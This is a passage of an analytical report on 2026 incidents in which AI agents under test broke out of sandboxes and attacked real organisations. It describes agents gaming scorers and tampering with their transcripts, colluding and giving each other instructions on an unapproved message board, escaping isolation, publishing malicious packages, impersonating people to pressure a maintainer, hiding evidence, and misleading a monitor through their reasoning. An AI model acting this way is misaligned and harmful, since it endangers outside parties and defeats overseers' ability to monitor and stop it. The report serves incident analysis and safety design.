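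The gap in the sandbox also affected training, because OpenAI trained the main model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. In rare cases during training, agents without any official means of communication found ways to collaborate, and OpenAI found that training reinforced this. The model retained what it had learned even after the July rebuild of the package service erased the messages on the board.

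### Why the agents kept going

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post that accompanied the technical report, lists four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

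These agents rarely gave up on any task. Developers usually want that persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't do a day's work alone. But the more these agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow, to measure the most they could do.

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Like the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored, this rule existed only as text. It may even have made things worse. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. OpenAI's scoring software checked only the flags, so the agents could have submitted them and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that a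 scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next days on unnecessary attempts to fake a legitimate solution or tamper with the scoring, and these led to the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that agents often recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the hacking, so "We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

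Agents also used the board to give each other instructions that no person had approved. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after concluding that it should not. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Indirect prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here the messages came from other agents in the test, not an outside attacker.

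GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained for public use, also took part in the break-in once it was running with reduced safeguards. This makes it harder to blame the unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence. Whatever restraint the models had learned was not enough to contain them without controls at the other levels.

### The service that joined the sandboxes

The sandboxes were supposed to separate the agents from the internet and from one another. Both separations depended on the package service, which every sandbox could reach and which could reach the internet to download packages. Until July, the agents also shared one credential for using it. Misusing this one program defeated both kinds of isolation, which made it a common cause of failure.

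Other controls worked but did not stop the agents. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then connected through the package service.

The number of agents made an open route much more dangerous. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in July. Suppose that 20,000 agents run and that each has only one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one finds it is

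1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If the agents cannot communicate, we would expect two to escape. If they share a message board, every agent that reads about one escape may escape too. Isolating agents from one another therefore limits the damage from every other gap. OpenAI lost that protection because the service that let the agents reach the internet also let them communicate with each other.

For the test, OpenAI had also deliberately switched off several controls used in its public products: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and, in its coding agent Codex, an optional review of risky actions by a second model. This was partly justified, because a filter that blocks hacking also blocks a test of hacking. But the agents only needed freedom to attack their assigned target, so a control based on an action's destination could have stayed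 on without affecting the result.

OpenAI also had no monitors reading the agents' reasoning. It had used such monitors for some time, but mainly on its staff's coding agents, and had paid less attention to research runs. This was probably the most serious omission, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The model-level restraints were weak and the usual filters were off, so containment depended on the sandbox. OpenAI was running its tests with several elements of defence missing, whereas the IAEA's advisory group would not accept running a nuclear plant with even one missing.

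### What staff saw and decided

The agents used previously unreported flaws in the package service, so OpenAI could not simply have installed a fix in advance. But it had evidence well before the break-in that agents were misusing the service. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next | What stayed open |
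|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board | The board and the route to the internet |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Administrator rights, which agents had gained the day before and kept until 5 July |
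| 5 to 7 July | Responders found that agents had become administrators of the service | They repaired and rebuilt it, and tests resumed | The agents' access to the service, and the service's access to the internet |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the monitoring tool had raised an alarm and responders had correctly identified the cause. The advice to carry on meant that the alarm had no effect. OpenAI has not explained that advice, but the suspicious network activity may have looked normal for a hacking test.

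The July repair was more thorough but dealt with only part of the problem. Staff withdrew the shared credential, blocked the known flaws and restricted the requests that agents could make. These measures would be reasonable against a human intruder, who would have to find another way in once locked out. But on 7 July OpenAI approved the restart of its tests, which launched new agents on the same model, with the same kind of impossible task and a connection to the same service.

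The late May warning could have changed that decision. It showed that agents were sharing what they discovered, so blocking one flaw would leave many agents searching for the next and ready to share it. The leaders who had the authority to keep the tests closed in July knew about the flaw but not about the board, which the company's security responders had noted on 27 June.

OpenAI's leaders may also have considered the lack of monitoring before the incident and accepted it. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished in The Straits Times, reports that two employees warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The account rests on unnamed employees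 and on messages that the reporters saw.

OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier is only partly convincing. The company attributes it to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These factors were not independent, because impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help, and the search led them to the message board. The combination was also not unexpected by July, because agents had built a message board in May and reached the internet through the package service in both May and June. Researchers also told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May.

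### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

After the incident, OpenAI tested what would have happened with its normal safeguards in place. It reports four results:

- With the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100.
- The second model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
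- Its filters against dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe.
- Its current monitoring of model reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and calls the first two preliminary. The results also reflect well on its public products, since they suggest that customers were never at similar risk.

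A hundredfold reduction is large, and it shows that written instructions can help. Better instructions are easy to add and need not stop an agent from attacking its assigned target. But OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it writes that the tendency "can drop" by this much, which suggests a best case. If the reduction applied equally to the roughly 700 agents in the attack, seven would remain. Seven agents could hardly have done everything that 700 did, but one is enough to find a way out and tell others. OpenAI also does not say whether the agents in the new test could read messages from other agents. Such messages had drawn many agents into the real attack.

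The filter result is the least useful. It confirms that the filters recognise hacking, but OpenAI had turned them off because they would have prevented the evaluation that led to the incident.

The monitoring result matters more, because a monitor can watch a test without interfering with it. It also has the most obvious bias, because OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to improve how its monitoring recognises this kind of behaviour. Uber's engineers similarly fixed their software before simulating the Tempe crash. A monitor built before July might have missed some of the agents' behaviour.

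Even so, METR's evidence makes the claim plausible. The agents described their plans to cheat in plain words and rarely seemed to be hiding from people. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, apparently on the assumption that it would not read their reasoning. Some rigged their tools so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, though only as small trials. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. In either case, a monitor that relies only on recorded actions is easier to fool than one that also reads the reasoning.

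Paging the security team would not have been enough by itself. The staff on call on 27 June had an alarm and a correct diagnosis but let the run continue. The retrospective test shows that OpenAI could have known more than a day earlier, but whether it would have stopped the agents depends on who received the page and what rule they followed.

### What the outside investigators found

METR reported that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, so checking a few runs at random could easily have missed them.

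The board let agents do things that none could have done alone. One agent became a coordinator, handed out hundreds of assignments and at times sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. For example, an agent normally learns nothing about how its work is scored, because its run ends when it submits, so some agents left behind programs that would report to the board afterwards. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring software.

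METR also reached a different view of the motive. OpenAI wrote in its first disclosure, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many had both aims, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's August post also describes how much the agents thought about the scorer, so the two accounts are closer than they were in July.

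The difference affects the choice of remedy. The agents could already calculate the flags and were looking for a way to make a cheat appear legitimate, so keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough. A scorer that gave credit for correctly reporting a task as impossible would have removed much of their reason to disguise a cheat.

METR's access was unusually good for an outside group, but narrow. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings, though METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators also admit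 that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they were being deliberately deceptive. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the judgements about motive, which depend on a model's interpretation.

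METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how its staff responded. Its investigation therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the faulty training tasks, the decisions of May to July and the retrospective tests. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the incident's details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". METR's researchers, however, considered the exercise an excellent precedent. An investigation that OpenAI invited, scoped and could redact is a good start, but it falls well short of the NTSB's inquiry into the Tempe crash, which also covered the company's management.

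### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the main model and restricted access to its weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's lasting changes cover all four levels.

OpenAI is changing its training to address what its models learned from broken tasks. The company says, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, that an agent facing a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely. More of the software that scores training tasks will now assess how the agent reached its result as well as whether it succeeded. The difficulty will be teaching agents to ask or stop without producing models that declare every hard task impossible.

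The changes to the sandboxes are more certain to help, because they don't depend on a model's restraint. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet directly or through another service, and isolates them at two layers. Supporting services must not offer a weaker route around the boundary. These changes close the route the agents used, whereas the early July repair only blocked particular ways of exploiting it.

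OpenAI reported in August that it had extended its reasoning monitors to reinforcement learning and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and that it aimed to cover all work in which a model has tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the run if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm. It is working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

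On 27 June, staff in effect asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping the run. Under the new rule, they would instead have to ask whether the alarm was certainly false. The alarm was not certainly false, so the run would have stopped if the monitor had rated the activity as severe.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July. A pause half an hour after the first alarm would have come at 12:33, before agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Thirty minutes would also have been quick enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to develop. It may be too slow for faster agents, which is a good reason to finish the automatic shutdown.

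The rule is most likely to fail because of frequent false alarms. Uber limited its emergency braking because unnecessary stops disrupted testing, and a research team whose runs keep stopping will face similar pressure to dismiss alerts as false. OpenAI has promised to define more clearly who may pause a run and who must approve its restart, which should make that pressure easier to resist.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real systems.

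## Claude models that attacked real systems during tests

Anthropic began its search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by the next day had found three incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three organisations had replied by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

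The search missed some runs. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR came across another set of runs with internet access and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to read. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

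### The four incidents

All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a flag from a fictional target, much as in ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual filters against hacking, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

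| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Made its target unreachable by mistake, tried to give up, and found that the command for ending the task did not work | Gained administrator access to an outside machine, collected passwords and read one person's details | Used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Could not find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Copied user records and, in one run, deleted an account | Lost access when the company's server stopped responding |
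| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that it expected the fictional company to install | Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | Ran out of time |
| Unreleased research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours, and went looking for it | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | Recognised a real company and stopped |

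Mythos 5 made the most effort. It had found instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish one under that name, with hidden code to steal passwords. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a number, but failed. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted.

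PyPI removed the package within an hour. The code would have run on any computer that installed it, but Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them, which limited the damage. In July Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs had done the most harm, because they reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. By September it was most worried about the behaviour of Mythos 5.

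### Why one open connection was enough

The Claude models only had to use a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws before they could leave their sandboxes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had properly checked that the environment was sealed. The instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack, and no monitor could step in during a run. Once the configuration failed, only the model's own judgement could keep the hacking exercise off the public internet.

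The same mistake also weakened that judgement. A model told it has no internet access has some reason to think that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that the target is real. The misconfiguration was therefore a common cause of both failures, in network isolation and in the model's judgement.

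In three of the four incidents, the models also had reason to look elsewhere, because the intended target had disappeared or the model had failed to get the flag from it. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was the intended solution in the fourth. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work with no human involvement, so a model could act on a bad early decision for a long time.

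### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic later stopped the transcript at various points and questioned the model. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. When asked who had authorised it, it always said that nobody had.

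Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and, one step later, that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the systems' date was 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning and running tests to work out whether its surroundings were real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. About 600 steps later it saw a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed that the machines were part of the exercise. Anthropic worries less about this incident because the model had tried to give up eight times.

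In July Anthropic found the behaviour of the research model, the newest of the three it had studied by then, somewhat reassuring. It wrote that the pattern was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately". It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and later experiments were much less reassuring.

### Replaying the transcripts with changes

The researchers studied the three incidents disclosed in July by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, changing what the model had just read, and letting it continue many times. This showed which changes affected the model's actions.

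| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route to publish the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
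| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer ban in the user's message | 0% |
| Research model | A made-up name in place of the real company's | It stopped in 0% of replays, compared with 5.5% before |
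| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | It stopped in 100% |

The 5.5% is the most disappointing number. The research model's decision to stop had been the best news in the July report, but when Anthropic replayed that moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model nearly always kept going. It might still have stopped later. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

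1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

But if the same reasoning leads it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Reminders of the rules helped, but the effect faded quickly. When a message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. With one step of its own work in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three steps, 40%. It never stopped without a reminder. The original run lasted 1,881 steps, and an old instruction seems to do little to stop a model already on the wrong course. A clear rule at the start might have kept the model from forming its plan, but the replays could not test this because they began with the plan well under way.

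Anthropic had more success when it told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic replayed the model from the point where its target disappeared, it always gave up within four steps. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up in January, but its command for doing so was broken.

### Re-enactments with newer models

A replay begins with misconduct already in the transcript, so it may overstate how often a model would misbehave from a fresh start. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Another AI system played the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's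 system.

Mythos 5 did something of this kind in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22%, so the rate did not fall steadily with each generation.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because nobody knows how often real work creates such conditions. The results are also hard to interpret because, in every harmful run, the model had correctly said that its surroundings were fake in some way. Anthropic can't yet tell whether a newer model recognised that the situation was staged and behaved as it never would towards real people, or whether it has the same habit as Mythos 5 of finding a reason to think that nobody will be hurt.

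A second set of re-enactments gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without testing the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, no released Claude model attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

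### Which controls would have caught the incidents

Anthropic then ran several of its controls on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Control | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Hacking filters of Claude Fable 5, a released model | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto-mode judge from Claude Code | Caught, blocking 66% of actions | Caught, blocking 55% | Mostly missed, blocking 7% |
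| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed, flagging about 1% | Caught, flagging about 50% | Caught |

The hacking filters would have ended each session almost immediately because they react to the instructions for the exercise. Even when given only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript. This is good evidence that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack with Fable 5, but it gives little guidance on how to protect a hacking test, which cannot run with those filters on.

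The auto-mode judge has a similar limitation. Its instructions tell it to allow normal capture-the-flag work, and the research model's attack looked like exactly that. (Anthropic does not use this judge in hacking tests either, since it would interrupt them too often.)

The live monitors are the only control in the table that is both meant for such tests and able to stop one in time. They look for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When they find either, they block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic built them after discovering the incidents, so their perfect score on three known cases was to be expected. Their design is still promising because a monitor doesn't need to judge the model's intent to check whether a sealed environment has reached the internet.

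### How the model's reasoning persuaded a monitor

The offline monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, followed by a second filter. It reads the tested model's reasoning as well as its actions. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

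The same argument got past controls at both the model and execution levels. Mythos 5 reasoned its way past its own objection to publishing the package, and the monitor read that reasoning and accepted it. Counting the model's judgement and the monitor as two separate layers would overstate the protection here, because the monitor was least useful where the model's judgement had failed. Measurements of judges that review an agent's actions also show them missing the same cases. Those judges see only the action, whereas here the model's written argument passed the error to the monitor.

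Shared blind spots alone do not seem to explain why the monitor missed the danger, even though it and the model it watched were both versions of Claude. The same monitor recognised the danger when the agent's reasoning was removed. This result also helps explain why the auto-mode judge, which is never shown the agent's explanations, did well on this transcript.

However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. The offline monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raising an alarm if either run flagged a problem would have caught all three incidents. This would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms. Anthropic has said that it will make the offline monitor harder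 to persuade, and in the meantime it runs another monitor instructed to look for incidents like these.

The finding also matters for the search of 481 million transcripts, because Claude read those too. That search found the Mythos 5 incident again, so Claude was not misled in the same way. But Anthropic could check this because it already knew about the incident, and it would have no such check for a similar incident that nobody knew about.

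### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic's July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this view, the models followed their instructions but were mistaken, arguably with good reason, about where they were. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave much the same account in September, saying that the environment had accidentally misled the model and the model had believed it.

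By then Anthropic had changed its mind and described two kinds of misalignment. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The company also regretted using Claude's statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. It could therefore recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task. When questioned, it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers if told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing,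 it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that they were real. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

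The replays are more persuasive. If a false belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have made the attack less likely. Stronger evidence made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that the target might be real, but no less likely to attack it. The model changed course only when it was told outright that the host was real. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to attack, which is a fault in its judgement as well as in the information it was given.

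The July diagnosis fits Opus 4.7 better. It was mainly wrong about what it was permitted to do, and a clear ban stopped it completely. It was still careless, questioning its authority in only 1.5% of replays, but well-written instructions would probably have prevented the harm.

Both diagnoses can be true of the same incident. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic says, and so would a model that stopped when it was unsure. Fixing the configuration solves the problem if the cause was purely operational, but if the models' judgement was also at fault, similar incidents will happen wherever a model is deliberately given internet access.

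Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those METR had at OpenAI.

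### What Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it found one decision that probably made the problem worse. It had prepared some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without. The released version did slightly worse on safety tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic had some weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy.

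It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. An organisational decision had therefore removed a control at the data level and weakened the model's judgement, months before a misconfiguration left that judgement as the only control.

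Other training tasks may have taught models to assume that nothing they encounter is real, because many take place on mock websites, where that assumption is correct. In about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse something reckless or dishonest, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. Because that share was tiny and did not grow during training, Anthropic doubts that training was steadily rewarding the habit.

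The company had also struggled to keep faulty tasks out of its training set. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being impossible or open to cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open internet

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Like Anthropic, the institute had switched off the developers' hacking filters, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

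In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

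Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents in its own four incidents, but both occurred here. One agent edited its posts and left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as describing the GitHub case as "a severe form of dishonesty".

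The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the test. UK AISI acknowledges that human vigilance had narrowly prevented worse outcomes in several cases.

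Some of the causes were the same as in Anthropic's incidents. The agents had no instruction to avoid deceiving people, and an error in some of the prompts made the exercise look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most marked in Mythos 5. These findings, from outside Anthropic, support the company's second diagnosis. The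 paper also advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model had said it was in a simulation, which makes the 31% and 33% in Anthropic's re-enactments harder to dismiss.

UK AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default. It is adding both finer controls on network traffic and monitors that can block actions during a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

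### New rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules, which it also applies to itself:

- The test environment has no internet access by default and connects only to the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the evaluator has the model try to break out of the environment, under close human supervision.
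- The evaluator confirms that each task can be solved.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes beyond them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

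The rule about wording is sensible and easy to follow. If somebody misconfigures the network, a statement of fact becomes false and may mislead the model, whereas an instruction still applies. But the experiment with reminders suggests that written limits have less effect as a run goes on, so tests will have to rely mainly on isolation and live monitoring.

The new rules are weakest on verification. They leave most of the checking to the evaluators, even though the incidents arose because Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood how the environment was set up. The rules also allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, in which case Anthropic will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious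 code*, Irregular agreed that testing environments need more careful control and promised a white paper.

### The October disclosure

In September Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, some on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four break-ins and reports that they had minimal real-world impact.

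One case involved no hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about someone seen near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Instructions that allowed only reading would have prohibited the submission, and a browser that could not submit forms would have prevented it whatever the model decided.

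The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

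## How often failures involve more than one level

The Tempe crash, the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude incidents each involved missing or weak controls at several levels, but they may not be typical. Investigators study an accident closely when the harm is serious, and where several controls could each have prevented that harm, it happens only when all of them fail. Famous accidents will therefore include many in which several controls failed. Larger samples that include minor failures reduce this bias but don't remove it, because they still contain only failures that someone noticed and published.

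### A coded sample of 62 failures

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that companies should manage AI agents at four scales, each with its own methods. To test the idea, they looked for public failures that crossed those scales, using the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about harm from AI), the MIT AI Risk Repository, companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures.

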